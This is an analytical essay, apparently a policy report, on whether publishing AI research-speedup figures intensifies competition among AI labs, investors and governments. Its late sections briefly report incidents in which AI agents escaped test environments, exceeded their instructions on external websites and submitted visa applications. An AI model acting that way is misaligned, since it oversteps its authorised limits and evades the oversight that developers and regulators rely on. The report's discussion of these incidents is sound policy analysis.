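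Real companies seem to be somewhere in between. They buy most of the compute they can get or dare to pay for, but OpenAI has paused training several times. The model also leaves out much of what this section has covered. It assumes that a firm can't speed up by being careless and that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If racing firms took staff and chips away from safety research, *g* would fall. Fudenberg and Koh show that slower progress on safety tends to make racing easier to sustain and pacing harder, so these cuts could entrench the race.

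### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

A firm is more tempted to cheat on pacing when its rivals won't see its new capabilities for a long time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival starts racing once it finds out, but the firm that cheated keeps its lead.

Keep the same numbers, and assume that the danger is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety. With a delay of 0.3 units of time, cheating is worth about 0.38, less than the 0.40 from pacing honestly. With a delay of 1 unit it is worth about 0.41, so each firm is tempted to cheat and pacing breaks down. The two are equal at a delay of about 0.61. (The units are abstract, so this says nothing about how many months of secrecy real companies could tolerate.)

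Contrary to the usual worry about disclosure, Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an evaluator such as METR that works inside the company.

Disclosure has this benefit only at intermediate levels of danger, because pacing fails even with a very short delay if the danger is low and can survive any delay if the danger is high enough. Openness also doesn't guarantee restraint, since both firms racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is. Firms already racing would have to start expecting restraint from each other before better information could help sustain it.

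An earlier model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), gives a more mixed picture of transparency. A discussion in Davos in January 2026 partly prompted the paper. Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, both indicated there that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. The model assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. Neither firm goes beyond a certain level of danger when each sees at once that the other has stopped, but both may carry on until disaster strikes when news of a stop travels very slowly.

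The results also depend on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational and not the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news can at first do harm, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first, and both firms wait. Stopping becomes stable again only when news travels even faster. A modest increase in disclosure could therefore be worse than none in some circumstances, but this depends on stopping being permanent. OpenAI's pauses lasted only weeks, so the later model, where firms can slow down and speed up again, better matches how developers have behaved so far.

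### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their curves

In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5, a measure of progress that companies rarely share. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text during pretraining, the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each developer cross a limit only when it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

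Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as writing that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this concern. The disclosure covered pace but not methods.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the idea further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman still defended competition, crediting it with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

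The first visible response to OpenAI's disclosure came from Anthropic within days. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve, wrote that he was "responding in kind", and offered to work on shared measures. Anthropic may also have reacted in ways that outsiders can't see, and a few weeks is too short for new chip orders or changes in research plans to show.

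Kaplan thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining, when reinforcement learning teaches them to write code and solve scientific problems, and developers could easily game it. A limit on loss would also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, so a company could obey the limit and keep racing by moving its chips there from pretraining.

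## What rivals, investors and governments learn without disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic already knew a good deal about each other when they published their loss curves in late 2026. Each could buy access to the other's models and test them, and each employed people who had worked for the other. Publishing the pace of research can change what people do only if they learn something new from it, or come to believe something they had heard only as a rumour.

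### What leading developers learn about one another

Developers learn most from each other's products. Anyone can pay to use a public model and study its answers, and the model's release shows that the approach behind it works. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It kept the training method secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. The Chinese developer DeepSeek offered a comparable model ten weeks later, and in January 2025 it published the weights of a stronger one along with its training method. DeepSeek had already been working on similar methods, so it wasn't simply copying, but OpenAI's secrecy protected its lead for only about four months after release.

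Researchers also take what they know to competitors. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. California, where most leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, so Anthropic probably knew more about OpenAI than OpenAI knew about Anthropic. British law allows more of these agreements, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some of its British staff away from competitors for up to a year. This suggests that DeepMind expected their knowledge to stay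 useful for months.

Leaks are quick but usually vague. In November 2023, ten months before o1-preview came out, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which Reuters later linked to the work behind o1. At the time, it could say little more than that the system solved some school-level mathematics problems, and outsiders argued for months about whether this mattered. A rival could learn that OpenAI was trying something, but not how fast OpenAI was improving.

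The evidence on espionage is patchy because undetected cases never become public. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in 2022, he had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public. These cases show that outsiders can obtain secrets about methods, but not that any competitor went faster as a result.

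Anthropic redacted parts of the METR report, so it evidently believes that its competitors don't already have that information. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions cover METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down. A competitor could probably guess the headline figure from how much its own agents help, but it would find it much harder to guess which obstacles Anthropic had overcome.

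### The delay between internal and public capability

Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. GPT-4 fits this guess, since OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and announced it seven months later. The delay may have been shorter for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could use for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

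Six weeks is half of Kokotajlo's lower figure, but he starts counting earlier. A model can show a new capability during training, well before the company's staff start to work with it. Companies also sometimes announce a capability before they release the model, as OpenAI did when it warned about Astra's cyber capabilities nearly four weeks before release. The delay may well have shrunk since GPT-4, but a handful of models is too few to establish a trend.

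METR's work at Anthropic shows what outsiders can miss during the delay. Including newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made it hard to argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. As Mowshowitz explains, someone who looked only at public models could still make that argument.

METR also saw data on training compute and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that these data made METR's researchers confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. An outsider with only benchmark scores could not have ruled out that explanation. But even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

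The result surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Yet Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz thought they should have believed the companies sooner. Their surprise suggests that METR's confirmation persuaded them when Anthropic's own estimate had not.

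A fixed delay hides more progress when research goes faster. At 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, a three-month delay hides progress that would have taken nearly six months at the old pace, and a nine-month delay hides about seventeen months' worth. A developer would have to cut its delay almost in half to keep the public as well informed as before.

If AI also takes over more of the research, a hidden model can help build its successor, and a company could get through more than one generation of models before anyone outside hears of the first. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

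The other ways of finding out would become less useful at the same time. A researcher who changes employers knows how things stood on the day they left, and that knowledge goes out of date sooner when progress is faster. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo says that an automated project needs fewer people than earlier secret projects did, so fewer people could leak. He acknowledges that some kinds of training would be hard to hide, such as training on millions of customer conversations.

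### What investors already hear

Anthropic told prospective shareholders a lot about automated research before selling them any shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors could read the public version in late October. Its risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In that section, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

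Anthropic revealed more about its pace in a less dramatic statement in the prospectus, which said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must see or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be automation and not extra compute. An investor who looked this up could work out that Anthropic expected its progress to double in speed soon, if it hadn't already. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR published its estimate that same week, two weeks before the shares began trading.

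Investors have reason to trust a prospectus more than a blog post, because American law makes a company liable for materially misleading statements in its prospectus. But companies run a bigger legal risk by leaving out a danger than by including one that never materialises, so they list many, and investors may struggle to tell which ones matter. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the dangers in its prospectus and tried to sound like a normal company.

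Other company statements are easier to misread. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. An investor might take the second figure to mean that research was going eight times as fast.

The code figures are a poor guide to research speed. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the real speedup from them. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needed as much other work as before, Amdahl's law would let them at most double their output of code. An eightfold increase means much less other work now goes into each piece, perhaps because engineers try out ideas they would once have rejected without writing any code. One reader suggested that a team could test more ideas but find good ones only about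 as often as before. Other people at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions.

Large investors also receive private information, such as OpenAI's April letter about its advantage in compute, but a pension fund that has never invested in OpenAI doesn't get such letters. Google DeepMind's finances are included in those of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so Alphabet's shareholders get much less detail about DeepMind's research than Anthropic's shareholders get about Anthropic's.

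### What governments already hear

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024, for example, they tested o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests mostly measure dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, in models that are close to release. The two governments may therefore hear about a new capability some weeks early, but they learn little from the tests about how fast the developer's research is going.

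Few countries have even this. Ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, founded an international network of such institutes in November 2024, and China was not among them. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a set amount of training compute. The Commission learns about the model's size from this notice, but not about the speedup in research.

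Legislators often know less than their own government's specialists. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, again on the ground that the missing information could help rivals. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that Anthropic could show the evidence to a committee without publishing it, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's argument about rivals is much weaker for a confidential copy, though a committee might leak it.

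American legislators have also had to ask AI companies for information. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments, 51 House Democrats wrote to the two companies asking for explanations and called for hearings, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A legislator also has some reason to doubt what companies publish about themselves. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions.

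Kokotajlo expects the gap between what presidents and legislators know to widen. In his scenario, a company tells the White House about its secret AGI project so that a whistleblower can't alarm an uninformed president into shutting it down. The president, once briefed, would see the whistleblower as a traitor. Congress and the public would still know very little.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

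Kokotajlo claims that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and he is right about the Soviet Union. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* covers several Soviet spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. American officials didn't realise how much had leaked. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) recounts that in 1944 they wrote in the project's internal history that they had stopped any substantial leak to foreign spies. A developer that is sure its rivals know nothing could be making the same mistake.

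Congress knew more about the atomic bomb project than the comparison suggests. Patterson (1945), deputy to Secretary of War Henry Stimson, recalled in a memo to him that Stimson had spoken to the Speaker and other House leaders about a year before. Officials had also described the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret sessions. The project involved some 120,000 people, and other members had heard a good deal about it from their constituents. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports more than 1,500 leak investigations.

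Still, only seven or eight members knew about the $800 million that congressional leaders secretly got approved, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Stimson persuaded Senator Harry Truman to drop an inquiry into the spending, according to the National Constitution Center. Truman learned what the money was for only when he became president in April 1945. Although many members had heard rumours, hardly anyone in Congress could have debated whether to build the bomb.

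American intelligence on other countries was much less reliable than the Soviet Union's. Houghton writes in a dissertation on the subject that American experts thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The same intelligence services had discovered in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. A government can therefore learn by spying how far its rival has got, but Kokotajlo's example doesn't show that it usually will.

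The German case supports his view of racing better than his view of spying. Fear of a German bomb was a main reason for the project, but work continued at full speed after that fear had gone. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because of the news.

The Soviet response fits Kokotajlo's argument less well. Stalin had received reports from spies for years but ran only a small programme during the war. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, he put the work under a special committee with priority over other projects. The end of the war had also freed resources, and the destruction of a city is much stronger evidence than a statistic. But the case shows that a government can know about a rival's project and still not race hard until it sees proof. If China's leaders have learned from spies that American AI research is speeding up, a confirmed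 figure could still change what they do.

The comparison applies less well to companies, because their researchers can change employers. Fuchs could hardly have left Los Alamos for a job in a Soviet laboratory, but OpenAI can learn about Anthropic by hiring its researchers, without a spy network.

### Who would learn something from a published speedup

Disclosure would give new information to most legislators, most governments without a testing institute, and smaller developers and investors who get no private briefings. Some of these groups could restrain AI development, and others could fund more of it. A leading developer would learn a little, mainly how capable a rival's unreleased models are, some weeks or months before it could test them. Disclosures about research speed would mostly confirm what it already suspects from using its own agents.

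An outside estimate mainly adds credibility for investors who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, and probably for China's government if its spies have done well. The Soviet example suggests, though, that credibility alone can matter a great deal. A published speedup offers neither new facts nor added credibility to officials and large shareholders who have already seen the evidence in private.

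These answers also depend on what is already public. METR has published a figure for Anthropic, so few people would learn anything from seeing it repeated. People would learn more from the first comparable figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or from a later figure for Anthropic if it had risen from two to four.

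## How governments have responded to visible AI advances

Governments have reacted publicly to several striking AI advances since the start of 2025. If such advances draw governments into the race, we would expect officials to have responded by funding more AI development or removing rules that slowed it. But they could also have added rules, or tried to hold back another country's developers without speeding up their own.

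### The United States after DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that before R1 the United States had seemed comfortably ahead, with at least four companies at the frontier and no Chinese company able to match them. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the model underlying R1 cost less than $6 million, a figure that excluded earlier research and experiments.

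On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in value, then the most any company had lost in one day. Investors first reacted to a rival's advance by fearing that developers would buy fewer chips if they could train good models so cheaply. The shares rose 9% the next day.

President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call", and many people urged the government to make sure that America won the race with China. But much of what looks like the American response was already under way:

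| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump, on his first day in office, repeals President Biden's order on AI safety reporting |
| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on data centres |
| 23 January | Trump orders officials to change policies that hold back AI and to write an action plan |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall; Trump speaks of a wake-up call |
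| April | The government requires licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| July | The White House publishes the plan, *Winning the Race*, and lets H20 sales resume |

Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's order, so R1 can't explain the repeal. R1 may have influenced what officials wrote in the action plan, but Trump had asked for the plan four days before the market fell.

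The idea of a government crash programme was also older. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman wrote soon afterwards in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that this view had so far had little influence on military or industrial policy. The closest the government had come by the end of 2025 was the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered that November. In the order he compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but its purpose was to speed up science using the Department of Energy's data and supercomputers, and an executive order cannot itself provide new money.

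R1 strengthened the case for limiting China's supply of chips, and Amodei cited it when he called for tighter export controls. Such controls may slow China's developers, but they don't give American developers more compute. The US government relaxed the H20 restriction after three months.

R1's main effect on American policy was probably to give opponents of regulation an argument. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples of officials citing a race with China to argue against regulation. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Senator Ted Cruz said that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by adopting European-style rules. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws also warned about China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop the ban.

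A government can intensify a race without spending anything by removing rules. Doing so may also leave it less informed, since Biden's order had required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and safety tests.

### Why a close rival can be a reason to stop

Goldstein and Salib thought American officials had drawn the wrong conclusion from R1. They doubted that China had caught up, since OpenAI had already announced a much stronger model, o3. But if China had caught up, they argued, both countries should have become more interested in a truce, because each now had a serious chance of losing the race.

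Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth -200, and an agreement to share the benefits is worth 20. A country with a 95% chance of winning expects to gain 85 by racing, so it races. If its chance falls to 50%, it expects to lose 50 by racing, so the agreement is much better. It prefers to race only if its chance of winning is above about 73%.

The calculation changes if the other country will race regardless. Racing then has an expected loss of 50, while staying out has a certain loss of 200. In January 2025 no agreement was on offer, which may be why so many Americans took R1 as a reason to go faster. Goldstein and Salib wanted the two governments to make an agreement, starting with a joint laboratory led by one American and one Chinese chief executive.

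They also describe a case in which the leader should race harder. If AI advances make further advances come faster, each step ahead is worth more than the last, so a country that is already winning gains most by pressing on. A published research speedup is evidence of this process. It might therefore do more than R1 did to encourage the American government to race, even though it would be good news about an American company rather than bad news about a Chinese one.

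### Claude Mythos and the banks

After Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called the heads of large banks to a meeting about the danger the model's hacking skills posed to their systems. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts.

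The American government wanted to use Mythos as well as defend against it. Bloomberg reported that the White House was preparing to give federal agencies access. In May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering government review of new models before release, little more than a year after Trump repealed Biden's reporting rules.

These steps were mainly about security, and none of them paid for a competing model, although a government that buys access to Mythos adds to Anthropic's revenue and so indirectly to its compute budget. Officials also had an unusually clear problem, since a bank regulator knows what to do about flaws in banking software. No agency has an equally obvious job when a developer reports that its research is going twice as fast.

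### The Super Intelligence Force

By autumn 2026, officials were also dealing with AI agents that had exceeded their instructions, as OpenAI's had at Hugging Face and on federal websites. On 29 September, AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which the industry would largely police itself. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

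On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He wrote in a post that its job is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Its leader, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, told the Wall Street Journal that it would assess risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation, as AFP reported in Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The members also had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026).

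The task force began with safety, although its mandate suggests that the government wants to race. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it asked the president's science advisers to report on three kinds of risk: threats to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, dangers from biology and other dual-use applications, and failures to control models (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology.

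That week the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, took charge of building a system for developers to report hacks, breaches and similar problems early. The first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

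On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord. Companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord is not binding, so a company that misses the deadline may face only embarrassment. These measures put mild pressure on developers to be careful and don't give them more chips or money.

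Trump did not cite a particular advance as his reason for creating the task force. The incidents are a plausible cause, since much of its early work dealt with them, but the open letter from AI employees and the approaching midterm elections could also have contributed.

### India, South Korea and China

India had committed most of the money for its national AI programme before DeepSeek released R1. The cabinet approved the programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024, with about $1.25 billion over five years, and officials started looking for chip suppliers that August. On 30 January 2025, ten days after R1 came out, India announced that it would support the development of its own large AI models. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had defended the country's modest AI budget that week by pointing out how little DeepSeek had spent. R1 gave officials a new argument for the programme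 and perhaps a more ambitious goal.

South Korea is a better example of a government that spent more. In February 2025 it said it would obtain 10,000 advanced AI chips that year for a national computing centre. Officials cited DeepSeek both as a shock and as proof that a country could catch up. Korea had already planned the centre, but in May, within four months of when DeepSeek released R1, its parliament passed an extra budget that included about 1.5 trillion won ($1 billion) in new money for chips.

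Neither India nor Korea became a serious competitor to the leading developers as a result. India said it had lined up about 18,700 chips, less than 2% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and Korea's 10,000 were less than 1%. Both governments meant to share the chips among universities and companies rather than give them all to a single project.

Both were responding to R1, which suggested that a latecomer could build a good model cheaply, and DeepSeek had published how. A published speedup would be quite different news. If India's government read that an American company with over a million chips was now improving its models twice as fast, it might conclude that catching up had become harder.

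China's leaders gave DeepSeek more attention after R1's success, and Xi Jinping invited its founder to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs in February 2025. The Chinese state's private reaction to American progress is much harder to observe.

### Talks, bans and investigations

Some governments and legislators have responded to recent advances by trying to restrain AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December 2026 article *The AI arms race has a new front*. Neither government has yet accepted a limit on its developers.

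Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason magazine's November article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* reports that Casar gave priority that month to a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. Neither ban has become law.

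Casar's narrower ban is the most relevant to disclosure. Legislators who want to prohibit AI from improving AI need to know how much AI research AI already does, so they can define the offence and catch violators. A published speedup could help them argue for a ban, just as R1 helped people who wanted fewer rules.

The European Commission plans to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments. Since August, the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue, however, that the EU's AI Act exempts this kind of research.

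If the investigations go ahead, they will show that disclosure can lead a government to restrain the companies that disclosed. They may also discourage candour, because a developer that sees competitors investigated after admitting to an incident has a reason to keep quiet about its own, and perhaps about how fast its research is going.

### How far these cases resemble a published speedup

People could use, or at least test, R1 and Mythos, and the task force and the Commission were mostly dealing with incidents. A banker or a minister could see at once why these models and incidents mattered. A research speedup is an estimate with a wide margin of error, so officials might react to it more slowly, or not at all.

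METR's November estimate for Anthropic comes closest to a direct test of whether disclosure intensifies the race. When the British MP Liam Byrne asked for the unredacted report, he wanted more information rather than a British programme to catch up. But a government would need more than a few weeks to plan and fund such a programme, and many officials may never have read the report, since METR is a small organisation.

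Announcements of large sums can also make governments' responses to an advance look bigger than they are. Three weeks after R1's release, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Private companies had pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission said its own initial contribution would come from existing EU programmes.

Officials' stated reasons are not very reliable either. A minister who wants a bigger budget or a senator who already dislikes regulation has an incentive to cite a foreign rival such as China. Arbel and Tokson share the worry that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling. If so, even an insincere response to an advance could start a real race.

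South Korea's extra budget is the strongest of these cases that visible advances prompt governments to get involved, because the money was new and came soon after the event. But officials might have asked for more chips anyway. This evidence would not include secret military programmes, so it could seriously understate how much governments have done.

### What would persuade a state to race

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state has a motive to race to superintelligence only if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to whoever builds it first, and the state knows this. They want to show that people who believe both conditions hold should still oppose a race. They don't claim that either condition holds.

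They distinguish such a race from ordinary competition to stay ahead in technology. Most American statements after R1 were about ordinary competition. The action plan said that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economically and militarily, which is a much weaker claim than that one breakthrough could disarm China. The name "Super Intelligence Force" doesn't show that Trump expects a decisive weapon either, because on 29 September he had signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

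Katzke and Futerman argue that the advantage would be decisive only if AI increased military power too quickly for rivals to keep up and could defeat a nuclear-armed opponent's ability to strike back. A published speedup is relevant to the first condition, since faster research makes a sudden leap more likely, but it provides very little evidence about the second. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks.

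Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance of a sudden leap and a 10% chance that such a leap would overcome nuclear deterrence. It then puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 2%. If a disclosure persuades it that a leap is 60% likely, the chance of a decisive advantage triples to 6%. A nervous government might act on that increase, but officials who had dismissed the danger would probably still think it remote. A demonstration that AI could find hidden submarines or break into military networks would change their minds much more.

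A single figure such as METR's 1.9 is also consistent with gradual progress. Published figures that rose from two to four to eight within a year would be far more alarming. Regular disclosure could therefore have little effect on governments for some time, then a large effect if research began to accelerate sharply.

A state that became convinced an AI project would give a rival a decisive advantage might try to stop the rival instead of catching up. Katzke and Futerman point out that if others can see this advantage coming early on, they have time to interfere. They might hack the project, threaten its owner or attack its data centres. A government would be most likely to do this if it felt too far behind to win.

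Such a state might also prefer to negotiate. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both countries would rather hold back together than race, and each races only if it expects the other to. They think countries could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That seems optimistic for commercial developers, whose automated research runs on the same chips as their products. Counting the chips from outside would not show how they were being used, so the two governments would need inspectors inside the companies, or figures they could trust on how much research the AI was doing.

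## How investors and smaller developers respond, and whether newcomers speed up the frontier

Private investors can act faster than governments, and during 2026 they put billions of dollars into new companies that want AI to do AI research. *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (虎嗅, 2026), a Chinese article, gives an incomplete count of more than $5 billion between January and mid-October. Later announcements bring the total above $6 billion. Visible advances in AI seem to attract new companies, but it is less clear that published figures on research speed contributed much, or that the newcomers make the most capable AI arrive sooner.

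### New companies that automate AI research

| Company | Origin | Money raised | What it wants to automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricursive Intelligence | Launched December 2025 | $335 million by January 2026 | Chip design |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Incorporated about December 2025 | $650 million by May 2026 | AI research first, then other sciences |
| Mirendil | Founders left Anthropic in December 2025 | $1.2 billion by November 2026 | AI research, as a tool for other organisations |
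| Discovery Loop | Founded August 2026 | $1.2 billion by December 2026 | Machine learning, science and engineering |

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who created AlphaChip, Google's system for laying out computer chips, founded Ricursive (spelled with an i). It launched with a $35 million seed round, a start-up's first large investment. Less than two months later, it announced another $300 million at a $4 billion valuation, according to its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026). Goldie's stated reason, as quoted by VKTR, is that slow chip design "is holding back the field".

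Recursive Superintelligence, which has about 25 staff, works directly on AI research. Google's venture arm, GV, was one of the two lead investors in its $650 million funding round, which valued the company at $4.65 billion. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* sums up the reasoning as "AI is code, and now AI can code."

Discovery Loop's chief executive is Jeff Dean, formerly chief scientist of Google DeepMind. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reported 43 staff and more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents try to improve the company's models and infrastructure. He gave no figure for how much the loops had improved the models.

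These sums are huge for companies with so few employees, but small compared with what frontier developers spend. At Anthropic's rate of compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, $6 billion would last about eight weeks.

### What founders and investors were reacting to

Founders and investors mostly point to what AI models can do. Chen Yongchao, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, worked on automated research at Google in 2025, when models were not yet good enough for it. He decided to found a company, Chaoyan, after an update to Claude in early 2026 made it able to run experiments from start to finish, according to *95后清华助理教授让AI自我进化，不到半年融资4亿* (陈, 2026). Chaoyan started in June and had raised nearly 400 million yuan (about $60 million) by September. A New York Times story about Recursive, reprinted in The Star as *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving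 AI* (2026), also opens with the coding models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in late 2025.

Mirendil's investors could also ask Harsh Mehta, a Mirendil founder who had built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automated research, how well such research worked. In *Mirendil*, Hamid (2026) explained his firm's investment by saying that there were, for the first time, "real signs of models doing meaningful AI research".

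The dates also make it unlikely that disclosure started this wave. Anthropic published figures on its own automation in early June 2026, in the essay *When AI Builds Itself*. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" then "erupted on social media", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. By then, Ricursive and Recursive had together raised nearly a billion dollars. Mirendil announced its first $200 million on 24 June, about three weeks after the essay, but its founders had left Anthropic six months earlier (Dina 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*).

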